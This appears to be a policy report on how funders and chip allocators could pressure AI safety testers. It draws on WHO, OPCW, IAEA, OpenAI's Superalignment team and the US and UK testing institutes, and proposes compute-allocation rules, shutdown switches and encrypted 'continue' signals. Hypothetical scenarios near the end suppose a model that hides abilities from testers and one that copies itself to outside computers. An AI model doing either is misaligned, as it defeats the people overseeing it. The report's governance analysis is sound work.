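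By the second increase, the largest contributor, the US, was leaving. Trump ordered another withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The US had provided about $1.3 billion for 2022–23, most of it voluntary, and it left without paying its assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025. Members cut the proposed budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the WHO planned to reduce its staff by almost a quarter. The withdrawal did great damage, but that doesn't show that the US controlled the WHO. A funder that has left can no longer threaten to leave, and it can regain that leverage only by offering to return.

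### The removal of José Bustani

Weapons inspection is more like the work of a safety body than health work is, because inspectors may find something a powerful member would prefer they didn't. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and checks that countries destroy their stockpiles. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended.

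By early 2002 the US wanted Bustani out. It accused him of mismanaging money, damaging staff morale and taking ill-considered initiatives. He said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. That would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the US was building a case for war. American officials denied that this was the reason.

The US paid about 22% of the organisation's budget and, according to press reports, threatened to withhold the money if Bustani stayed. A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March. The US then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

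Dismissing Bustani required two thirds of the votes cast, so abstentions didn't count. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted against dismissal, he would have kept his job. Fear for the budget may explain some of the abstentions, but governments could also have believed the complaints about his management, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with the US over something else. We can't tell from the vote alone which of these motives they had.

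Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, a year after his successor took office, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It considered the independence of international civil servants an essential guarantee and reasoned that members would undermine it if they could remove a head at will. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 for moral injury.

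The case shows that a major funder can organise the removal of an inspectorate's head, and that a court may act too late to reverse it. The case doesn't show that any inspection changed. The removal also relied at least partly on formal power, because the members claimed a right to dismiss Bustani and did so by vote.

### Who pays for nuclear inspections?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which are checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and funds most of this work from its regular budget. A 35-member Board of Governors proposes the budget and the General Conference of all members approves it. If the conference disagrees, it sends the budget back to the board with recommendations. All members pay on a fixed scale that spares poorer countries part of the cost of safeguards. The US pays about a quarter of the budget.

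This makes it hard for one funder to pay for a friendly inspection or refuse to pay for a hostile one. Large contributors have more influence over the total budget. From the mid-1980s until 2003, they largely held it to zero growth after inflation, even as the inspectors' workload grew. A tight budget limits how many sites inspectors can visit, even if no one tells them which sites to skip.

Voluntary contributions fill some of the gaps. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring would cost about €9 million a year, and donors paid for a good part of it. These donors helped decide the scale of the monitoring, but that is much less control than deciding what the inspectors would report.

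The IAEA has contradicted its largest funder, the United States, on at least one important occasion. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The US later opposed a third term for him but dropped its objection, and the IAEA's board reappointed him in 2005.

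American money seemed to matter in 1982, when the IAEA's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. The US stopped taking part in the agency and withheld funds, then returned the next year after the agency's head confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The dispute was about membership rather than inspections.

A funder may also get what it wants without using money, and a budget would not show this influence. The US backed Yukiya Amano's election as ElBaradei's successor. In a leaked 2009 cable, which *The Guardian* published the following year, American diplomats reported that Amano had assured them of his support on key strategic decisions, including the handling of Iran.

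### OpenAI's 20%

The closest published case to an allocator refusing chips involves OpenAI and its own safety team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, to be used over four years. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. All said the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down.

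One of the people said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. According to a daily.dev summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, the team's share was 1–2%. If that second-hand figure is right, OpenAI broke the promise under the first reading and fell well behind it under the second, but was still on schedule under the third when it closed the team.

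The team published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but Kahn's source said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to products. OODA Loop summarises another report in which a team member said its requests were often refused, though that report may rely on some of the same people.

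The managers' reasons for refusing are less clear. Five people told Kahn that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman returned. That looks like punishment, or at least the loss of the one person who could win an argument about chips. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which fits ordinary scarcity better. Disagreement about the research is a third possibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman later told the *New Yorker* that he didn't really fit with much traditional AI safety work.

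OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. The company reassigned the remaining staff, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI merged the team into its wider research.

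This is good evidence that an allocator can shrink a research programme despite a public promise. It is weaker evidence of control beyond a formal role, because OpenAI's managers were also the team's bosses and could have closed it at any time. Nobody alleges that they used their control over compute to change a finding.

The people who spoke to Kahn stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company would change the paperwork. Such a clause can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced, so it may have affected what outsiders learned more than the refusal of chips did.

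### CAISSI and the White House

The American testing centre, CAISSI, changed its behaviour without any known change in its budget. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Officials had also made it withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued to test models and share the results inside the government.

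CAISI's leaders were in a weak position to resist. Some officials attributed the abrupt removal of one director in April to the White House's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The reporting line moved next. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 account that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, whose department formally contains the centre, had invited both men to help manage it. The Associated Press described the informal reporting line on 8 November, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

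Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In the October account, a White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a third reason.

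These readings are compatible, because a centre can gain money while losing independence. The White House requested $27 million for the centre, nearly three times its current allocation, but a larger budget would not show that the centre was becoming more independent.

The industry explanation fits the record less well. OpenAI lobbied policymakers to preserve the centre's powers and increase its funding. Developers might prefer a civilian tester they know to security officials who could delay a release. Officials who wanted security agencies to have more say seem to have halted publication.

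The evidence that the White House influenced publication is therefore about as strong as anonymous sources can provide. The White House could also influence the centre's findings, but nobody has reported that it asked the centre to alter a result. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, because the assessments are unpublished.

It is debatable whether this went beyond the White House's formal role. The president heads the executive branch, and his administration had already openly rewritten the centre's mandate, as Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported in June 2025. But no published document defines the informal reporting line, which makes it harder for Congress to hold anyone responsible. The arrangement may also depend heavily on the people involved. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After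 Tech Outages* reports that the administration replaced Cairncross later in November, so one of the two officials in the October plan has gone.

### Britain's access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models in September 2026 while its own funding was secure. Its access had been good until then. Besides Mythos, it had received Anthropic's Fable before release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords about the Fable access in June.

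The executive order of 2 June instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the US had it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release tests.

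Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

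The timing leaves some doubt about whether the request caused the institute to lose access to Mythos 5.1. The model came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after that of Mythos 5.1, and this is odd if the policy covered every frontier model. Perhaps the companies interpreted the policy differently, or OpenAI had already shared Astra when the request came.

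On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the block (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for restored access, announced it the next day. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

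No report suggests that the institute softened a finding to regain access, or that the US asked it to. But the episode shows that a government with no formal authority over a foreign tester could interrupt its work by speaking to the tester's suppliers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had pointed to this weakness in July. It called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Even such a regulator might not settle a case in which London and Washington gave an American company opposite instructions.

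### Which channels worked?

The table sets what changed in each case beside what remains unproven.

| Case | Lever | What changed | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO earmarks | Money for chosen programmes | Probably the balance of its work | How its staff would have spent the money |
| WHO, 2003 | Industry threat to US funding | The experts' report didn't | Whether the threat influenced the later strategy |
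| WHO, 2025–26 | Withdrawal | Budget and staff fell sharply | Any policy concession |
| OPCW, 2002 | A vote, with reported funding threats | The head lost his job | Whether money decided votes; any effect on inspections |
| IAEA, 2003 | Dependence on the US for a quarter of the budget | The finding on Iraq didn't | Quieter influence on other work |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Refusal of compute | The team did less ambitious research | Whether managers meant to punish it |
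| CAISSI, 2026 | Instructions and an informal reporting line | Publication stopped | Any change to a finding |
| UK institute, 2026 | A request to its suppliers | It lost early access for a time | Whether the request explains Mythos 5.1; any change to a finding |

Funders and suppliers have the clearest effect on what an organisation does when they earmark resources or refuse to supply a specific input. This requires no open dispute, because staff can't do work they lack the resources for. Threats to an organisation's whole budget have a mixed record despite looking more powerful, partly because carrying them out hurts programmes the funder values. In the two American government cases, officials probably achieved more through instructions and requests than they could have with money. This suggests that, for a global safety body, control over publication and model access deserves at least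 as much attention as the number of chips.

These cases are a poor sample, though, and make control look more common than it is. People remember Bustani because his removal was extraordinary, and few would write about an inspectorate whose largest funder disliked a report but still paid on time. Journalists covered the weeks when Britain lost its early access much more than the years when companies handed over their models.

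There is also a bias toward undercounting, because journalists rarely hear about findings that a director softened in advance, and former staff may have signed agreements that discourage them from describing such changes. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often funders get their way, and could overstate or understate it.

A fairer test would start by listing organisations that depend on a dominant funder, before looking at what happened to them. Researchers would then record each report that the funder liked or disliked and compare the funding that followed. Suppose they found 40 of each, with cuts after 10 of the disliked reports and 8 of the liked ones. Viewed alone, the 10 cuts could look like punishment, but a difference of 2 cases in 40 could easily be chance.

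Detecting softened findings requires another comparison. Outside experts could read a tester's raw results without knowing which company made the model, judge how serious the problems were, and then check whether the published report described them as equally serious. If reports understated problems more often for companies that supplied the tester's compute or early access, that would be evidence of influence. The British institute might be a good place to try this, because it could compare its reports on models that companies share voluntarily with its reports on open models that anybody can download. It would have to show outsiders its unpublished results, which the companies might object to.

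## Which allocation rules could limit the allocator's power?

Rules can take away some of the choices that give funders and suppliers control, such as earmarking money or withholding one input. Nobody appears to have tried such rules on a shared pool of AI chips. The best evidence comes from courts and a financial regulator with protected budgets, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

| Rule | How it works | Channel it narrows | Cost | How an allocator could get round it |
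|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | Each side gets a fixed share every year | Refusal of the whole supply | Chips go to a side that may not need them | Supply old chips, or supply them late |
| Cap on the discretionary share | The allocator controls only a small part of the pool | The size of any threat | Less room to back a good new idea | Attach informal conditions to the guaranteed part |
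| Multi-year budget | Members fix the money for several years | Renewal just after a critical report | Mistakes last longer | Let a fixed sum shrink as the pool grows |
| Assessed contributions without earmarks | Members pay into a general fund on an agreed scale | Control over research topics | Keen donors may give less | Pay late, or offer extra money with conditions |
| Independent committee | Experts with no stake award the discretionary share | Rewards and punishments | Slow decisions, few qualified people | Choose friendly members |
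| Published reasons and appeal | The committee explains refusals and a second panel can reverse them | Hidden motives | Staff time, and some risk to secrets | Give technical reasons that outsiders can't check |
| Supermajority for cuts | A cut needs two thirds of the votes | Sudden retaliation by one state | Poor allocations persist | Block increases while needs grow |

### How much can stay discretionary?

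A guarantee protects a recipient only if it is large compared with what the allocator can still refuse. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, a safety body that wants to risk no more than 10% of its output can have at most about 23 accelerators that the allocator can refuse for every 100 guaranteed ones. A body with 20,000 guaranteed accelerators could rely on the allocator for only about 4,700 more. If it relied on 15,000 more, a refusal would cut its output by 24%.

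A rule that caps the discretionary share at 15% of a 100,000-chip pool limits the allocator's power less than it appears to. Losing those 15,000 chips would reduce the output of a developer with 60,000 guaranteed chips by only about 11%, but it would reduce a smaller recipient's output by more. The smaller recipient therefore needs a guarantee that covers a larger share of its needs, or a separate limit on how many chips it can receive at anyone's discretion.

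The developer needs guaranteed compute too. With 60,000 guaranteed accelerators, it could start the four-month training run in the earlier example even if others objected.

The main drawback is that machines would sit idle. Either side could lend its spare chips, with a right to recall them at two weeks' notice. The agreement should count hours on loaned chips as used by the lender. Otherwise, the safety body would have a reason to run pointless jobs so that it appeared to need its full share.

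### Twenty thousand of which chips?

If the allocator supplies chips a third as fast as the newest ones, 20,000 of them do the work of about 6,700 of the newest. Members could define the guarantee in units of computation instead, but this would not account for other differences between chips.

The number of accelerators a model needs depends partly on their memory. A model whose weights fill 2,000 gigabytes needs at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, or 11 with 192 gigabytes. The connections between accelerators also matter, because those sharing a training run exchange results constantly. Twenty thousand accelerators in ten buildings, with ordinary links between the buildings, could run ten jobs on 2,000 accelerators each. But they probably couldn't train the safety body's comparison model, which needed 15,000 accelerators for six months.

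Job priority also matters. If the developer's jobs interrupted the safety body's at random, once every three days on average, a test that needs seven uninterrupted days would finish on the first attempt only about 10% of the time. The safety body would nominally have its 20,000 accelerators but would soon stop attempting week-long tests.

An entitlement therefore has to specify the chip generation, memory, largest connected block, queue priority and number of hours per month. Lists like this go out of date when new chips arrive. Under a simpler rule, the developer's engineers divide the pool into five blocks of 20,000 chips and the safety body picks one. The engineers then have a reason to make the blocks equally good. They might still make all five unsuitable for something only the safety body does, and the division might break up a large cluster, so the rule would work best alongside a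 short list of minimum standards.

### Do protected budgets hold under pressure?

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its funding from the central bank rather than through a yearly vote in Congress. By law, the central bank pays whatever amount the Bureau's director decides is reasonably necessary, out of the bank's "combined earnings".

In November 2025 government lawyers concluded that this phrase meant earnings after interest costs. By that measure the central bank was losing money, so the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, stopped asking for funds. The bureau warned that it would run out of money in early 2026, according to Sheppard's *Federal Court Orders CFPB To Continue Requesting Funding Operations Amid Defunding Dispute* (2026). On 30 December a court ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds.

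Two more courts rejected the lawyers' reading in March and September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, and Vought requested money under protest. A coalition of states brought the September case, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). The National Law Review says the bureau hasn't appealed any of the rulings, but Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported that it had appealed the March one, so the matter may not be over.

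The administration also tried to fire nearly two thirds of the bureau's staff, but an appeals court blocked the cuts (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). A guaranteed budget wouldn't have helped much without enough staff to spend it.

So far the guarantee has held, but only because courts enforced it. Its weak point was that the money moved only when the bureau's head asked for it, so a safety body's machine time should start on a fixed date without any request. The remedy also needs to account for the fact that machine time can't be stored. The September court declined to order funding for the 2026 fiscal year because the year was almost over. A safety body in that position would have lost its hours for good unless the agreement gave it replacement hours the next year, perhaps with a penalty on top.

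El Salvador's courts had a guarantee that looked stronger. From 1991 the constitution reserved at least 6% of the state's current revenue for them, and two successive legislatures had to approve any constitutional change. President Nayib Bukele's party abolished the two-legislature rule in January 2025. That December it removed the 6% guarantee in about six hours, according to *The Bukele Method of Changing the Constitution* (Dimas, 2025), and the next day the finance ministry asked for a $164 million cut.

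The courts had requested $533.4 million for 2026, according to El Salvador Now's *Judicial Branch Budget Subject to Executive's Will Following Fast-Tracked Constitutional Reform* (2025), so this was a cut of almost a third. El Salvador Now's *Judicial Branch to Eliminate 1,045 Positions Due to 2026 Budget Cut* (2026) puts the cut at $364 million, which seems too high because it would leave less than the $266.1 million that the final budget contains for pay alone. It also reports that the courts will lose 1,045 of their 11,761 posts and 16 of 18 planned building projects.

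The floor lasted for more than 30 years. Lilliam Arrieta, a lawyer writing in El Salvador Now's *Without the 6%* (2025), thinks it helped the constitutional court to rule against powerful politicians between 2009 and 2018, for example by letting independent candidates stand for election. But in 2021, four years before the courts lost the 6%, Bukele's party ended their independence by dismissing the constitutional court's judges and installing loyal ones.

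Honduras's government has reportedly broken a similar guarantee without repealing it. The constitution promises the courts a fixed 3% share, paid quarterly, but the payments often arrive late or short, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Honduras financial independence of the judiciary*.

Three countries are a small sample, and each had its own politics, but a written guarantee seems to help against yearly bargaining when an outside court can enforce it. It seems to do little against a majority that can rewrite the rules or replace the people in charge. An AI agreement would therefore need to protect its amendment procedure as strictly as the shares, and prevent the allocator from appointing the safety body's director.

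Vague wording makes an allocation rule easier to evade. El Salvador's courts now receive money according to their "reasonable needs", almost the same phrase as in the American bureau's law. But the bureau's own director judges its needs, while El Salvador's government and legislature judge those of the courts. Principles collected by ENCJ, a European network of judicial councils, call for objective and transparent criteria. For a safety body, specifying a number of chips and a delivery date would meet that standard better than requiring "adequate resources".

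### Guaranteeing the money

The safety body needs guaranteed money as well as guaranteed chips, because chips are of little use without paid staff. Members could set a five-year budget, with each year's contribution due 12 months early, much as the funders of CERN's computing grid pledge capacity in advance. However, members would have to wait longer to correct a mistake in the budget.

A state could get round a ban on earmarks by paying its assessed contribution in full and then offering the same amount again for tests of a rival's models. The body could limit earmarked gifts to perhaps 10% of its income, but if it were short of money, it would find it hard to refuse gifts above that limit.

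### Who awards the rest?

An independent committee could award the chips that nobody has a right to, but whoever appoints its members may control it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling AI oversight on the American board that oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five recognised experts, at most three of them from the same political party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. An allocation committee could similarly limit the number of members from any one country and recruit from lists kept by several national academies. Limiting members to one term would give them one less reason to please governments. A government could still leave seats empty, so the academies should be able to fill any vacancy that lasts more than, say, two months.

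Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate a risk from those who decide what to do about it, because the decision involves value judgements that can distort the estimate. By the same reasoning, the people who certify that a project needs 8,000 accelerators shouldn't also decide whether it deserves them.

Readers can spot a crude excuse in published reasons, but not a series of small, plausible ones. Quarterly figures on interruptions would help more with those. If the operators interrupted 40% of safety jobs and 10% of the developer's, they would have to explain the difference even if every interruption had a good technical reason. Some reasons would contain secrets, so the committee could publish a short version and give the rest to the appeal panel.

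Appeals could follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for technical disagreements among its staff. A panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, hears each case, and the complainant can appeal its decision. A chip dispute would need a ruling within about a week, and the committee would have to hold back the disputed chip hours until then. This would tempt the losing side to appeal every award. Deducting hours from a side that brings a hopeless appeal would discourage that, but it might also deter a small safety body with a good case.

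Supermajority rules make the first arrangement hard to change, so a low initial safety share could last for years. They also give a veto to any member with enough votes to block a change. At the International Monetary Fund, changing members' quotas takes 85% of the votes, and the US alone can prevent it. Requiring two thirds of the votes for cuts but only a simple majority for increases can't work in a pool of fixed size, because every increase for one side is a cut for another. Members could still let a simple majority allocate newly bought chips.

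### Who holds the machines?

If the safety body owned its 20,000 accelerators, nobody else could interrupt its jobs. Renting that many for a year would cost roughly $260 million to $530 million at the prices used earlier. Buying them might be cheaper over several years but would require most of the money upfront. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the American testing centre at least $84 million a year, enough to rent 3,200 to 6,400 accelerators if the centre spent nothing on staff.

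The government of the country hosting the machines could still seize them or cut off their power. If the safety body kept half of its accelerators in each of two countries, a seizure in one would cut its output by about 29% rather than end it entirely. But neither half could train the comparison model, so the body would give up some research every year to protect against a loss that might never happen.

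Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, described earlier, would use several physical limits to stop the US from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. It would place half of the computing capacity outside the US and give the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that shut the data centres down, though the draft treaty in the same document doesn't mention the switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights, so any four could keep a model locked.

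The number of members needed to use a switch affects the risk of a needless shutdown. If each of the nine independently has a 2% chance per year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, that risk is about 17% a year when any one member can act alone and about 1% when two must act together. But requiring two also weakens the deterrent against a government planning to seize the machines, because the government might be able to persuade or threaten enough members that no two would act together.

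Remote shutdown switches would also be impossible if the data centres were disconnected from outside networks, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends to protect the models. Members could instead station their own staff at each site, though the host government could expel those staff.

*AI 2040* goes further than Forethought's plan. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and American chips would run only while they received regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the US. This is safer than an off switch that someone has to reach in time, because the chips stop by default when the messages stop. But Forethought doubts that either government would actually withhold the messages. If the US broke the deal, China would have to choose between letting American chips keep running and seeing both countries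 lose their chips, which would do enormous and immediate economic damage.

The same problem makes shut-off powers a poor tool for ordinary allocation disputes. Everyone knows that a member that is 5,000 accelerators short won't shut off all 100,000 to get the missing 5,000.

A right to rent chips elsewhere is more useful in small disputes, because it gives the safety body an alternative to the allocator. The agreement could bar the developer from signing exclusive contracts with cloud companies and require member governments to license the safety body as a buyer. The body would also need money it could spend without the allocator's approval. An allocator might respond by cutting the body's share, arguing that it can get chips elsewhere, so the body's guaranteed share shouldn't depend on what it rents.

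### When needs change within months

The strongest objection to guarantees is that they fix today's guess about what each side needs. A new kind of attack or a breakthrough in testing could double the safety body's needs within months, while a five-year entitlement would leave the extra chips it needed with someone else. A developer might likewise need more machines for a few months to repair a model already in use.

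Members could keep a small reserve of computing power for emergencies, guaranteed to no one. Until it is needed, both sides could use it for short jobs that the operators may stop at an hour's notice. Deciding who may release the reserve is harder. If the allocator could declare an emergency, it would regain the discretion that the other rules had removed, and the safety body would gain chips by exaggerating a danger. The decision should go to a panel that gets no machine time from it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed risk monitoring team, which only estimates risks, is close to such a panel.

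Her rules for pausing a training run could also be adapted into a timetable for releasing the reserve. Any member of the technical staff could order a brief pause, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Similarly, one duty officer might release the reserve chips for three days, and the full panel might release them for 30. Two thirds of the members could then extend the release up to 90 days. After that, the danger would no longer be a surprise, and members could vote to change the ordinary shares instead.

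Officials would have to practise releasing a reserve quickly, because one that takes three weeks to release would be almost useless before a model launch. An American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, and the State Department still runs drills that aim for under ten minutes.

Temporary powers tend to last longer than the need for them. Forethought's draft treaty is officially interim, but members need not replace it until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, so it could last almost two decades. If emergency powers expire automatically, supporters must win a vote to keep them, rather than opponents having to win one to end them, but a frightened majority may keep renewing them. A limit on the total number of emergency days per year would be harder to stretch. Auditors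 could also publish a review three months after each release, comparing the danger the panel expected with what happened and showing how the hours were used. The limit probably won't stop members who decide to ignore it, since they wrote it themselves.

### If the agreement collapses

A country is likely to keep the machines in its territory. If the entire pool were in the developer's country, the developer might immediately go from 67,500 accelerators to 100,000, and the safety body would have none. Under the square-root assumption, this would raise the developer's output by about 22%, which might even give a government a reason to leave.

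*AI 2040* would limit the allocator's power partly through "cold storage", chips that each country holds back and that the other side can't easily destroy. According to Forethought, the stored chips are split in the same proportions as before the deal, with 80% in the US, 8% in China and 12% elsewhere. The active chips would be spread much more evenly by 2040, with 35% in the US, 20% in China and 45% elsewhere. If the governments destroyed the active chips, each country would return roughly to its old relative position. That might reassure the US, but it would make China reluctant to carry out a threat to destroy the active chips.

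A smaller pool could have an exit clause. Each contributor would get back the chips it had paid for, the safety body would keep its own, and a year's notice would give everyone time to prepare. But some would use that year to prepare to seize the safety body's machines. Keeping those machines and their backup data outside the developer's country would protect them better than the clause.

### What if the safety body is the problem?

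Guaranteed funding mainly protects an organisation's independence, and it can also protect an organisation that does its job badly. *Sistemas Judiciales Nº5*, an issue of a journal about Latin American courts, cites praise for the courts' fixed 6% shares in Costa Rica and El Salvador for protecting their independence. It also cites a finding that Argentina's court budgets rose by more than half in six years "without any visible positive results", and adds that a similar rise in Chile didn't improve performance either.

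Regular audits would help, as long as they judge the safety body on its work rather than on whether its reports were welcome. Auditors could check whether the body used its hours as planned, whether other laboratories can reproduce its results and how often its warnings prove wrong. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a specialised team, perhaps like the special inspectors general the US appoints for single programmes.

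If the safety body overreaches, for example by using its chips to build a competing model, the appeal panel should be able to order it to stop that project without reducing the rest of its share. Limiting the director to a single term of about six years would limit how long a bad director could stay and give any director less reason to please the people who vote on appointments.

The guarantee could last five years and then need a simple majority to continue. This would make the body answer to its members, but a state with 52% of the votes could wait for the renewal date and close the body by voting against renewal. It would be safer if a guarantee that wasn't renewed shrank gradually, perhaps by a quarter each year, from 20,000 to 15,000 and then about 11,000. This would give a useful body time to win back support, but the public would also keep paying for years if the body were useless.

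### A sample rule set

This is how the rules might fit together for the invented pool of 100,000 accelerators.

| Part | Accelerators | Who decides their use | How the part can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guarantee | 20,000 | Safety body | Mid-term cuts need two thirds of members in two votes a year apart; renewal after five years |
| Developer guarantee | 60,000 | Developer | As for the safety body |
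| Open awards | 15,000 | Independent committee, every quarter | Appeal panel can reverse an award |
| Reserve | 5,000 | Separate emergency panel | Back to the reserve after 90 days at most |

After their guarantees, the safety body is 20,000 accelerators short of its request and the developer is 30,000 short, so each could use all 15,000 accelerators in the open awards. If the committee found both sets of projects equally good, it might split the awards equally, which would bring the totals to 27,500 for the safety body and 67,500 for the developer.

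A guarantee set as a share of the pool shrinks when the pool does. If a supply problem cut the pool to 60,000 chips, the safety body's guarantee would fall to 12,000, too few for the comparison model. A guarantee fixed at 20,000 would avoid this, but fixed guarantees for both sides would total 80,000 chips, more than the pool would hold.

**A budget dispute.** Suppose the developer's home state pays half of the safety body's costs and stops paying after losing a vote. The rules prevent anyone from cutting the guaranteed chips and keep last year's budget in force, but they don't replace the missing money. If the body has saved six months' spending, it can run normally for a year on its savings and the other half of its income, while the other members negotiate or find new money. After that, the rules give them little help, and the body has to dismiss staff. An international court may order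 the state to pay, but a government that already ignores its obligations may not obey the order.

**A critical safety report.** In March the safety body reports that the developer's new model hides some of its abilities from testers. The developer can't take away the body's 20,000 accelerators. It can press the committee to refuse the other 7,500 next quarter, which would reduce the body's output by about 15%, but the committee gains nothing by agreeing and would have to publish a reason. The rules therefore protect the body's supply of chips fairly well, but the developer can still send its next model two days before release instead of two months. None of the four parts of the pool covers access to models, so the agreement would need a separate right of access with its own deadlines. A developer could also end its staff secondments, unless the contracts prevented it.

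**A sudden danger.** In July the safety body finds signs that a widely used model can copy itself to outside computers, and it needs 40,000 accelerators for six weeks to learn how. It has 27,500. The duty officer releases the reserve within an hour, bringing the total to 32,500. The extra accelerators raise the body's output by only about 9%, so a reserve of this size mostly helps with jobs that need a few thousand more chips to meet a deadline. To reach 40,000, the committee would have to take back, in the middle of a quarter, the 7,500 accelerators it awarded to the developer. The rules don't allow this, and the developer would appeal.

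If the safety body needed 50,000 chips, it would also have to use some of those guaranteed to the developer. Members could write an exception for extreme danger, but then the developer's guarantee would depend on whoever decided what counted as extreme. The developer might agree to stop training while the tests ran, which would free more than enough chips, but nobody could require it to under these rules.
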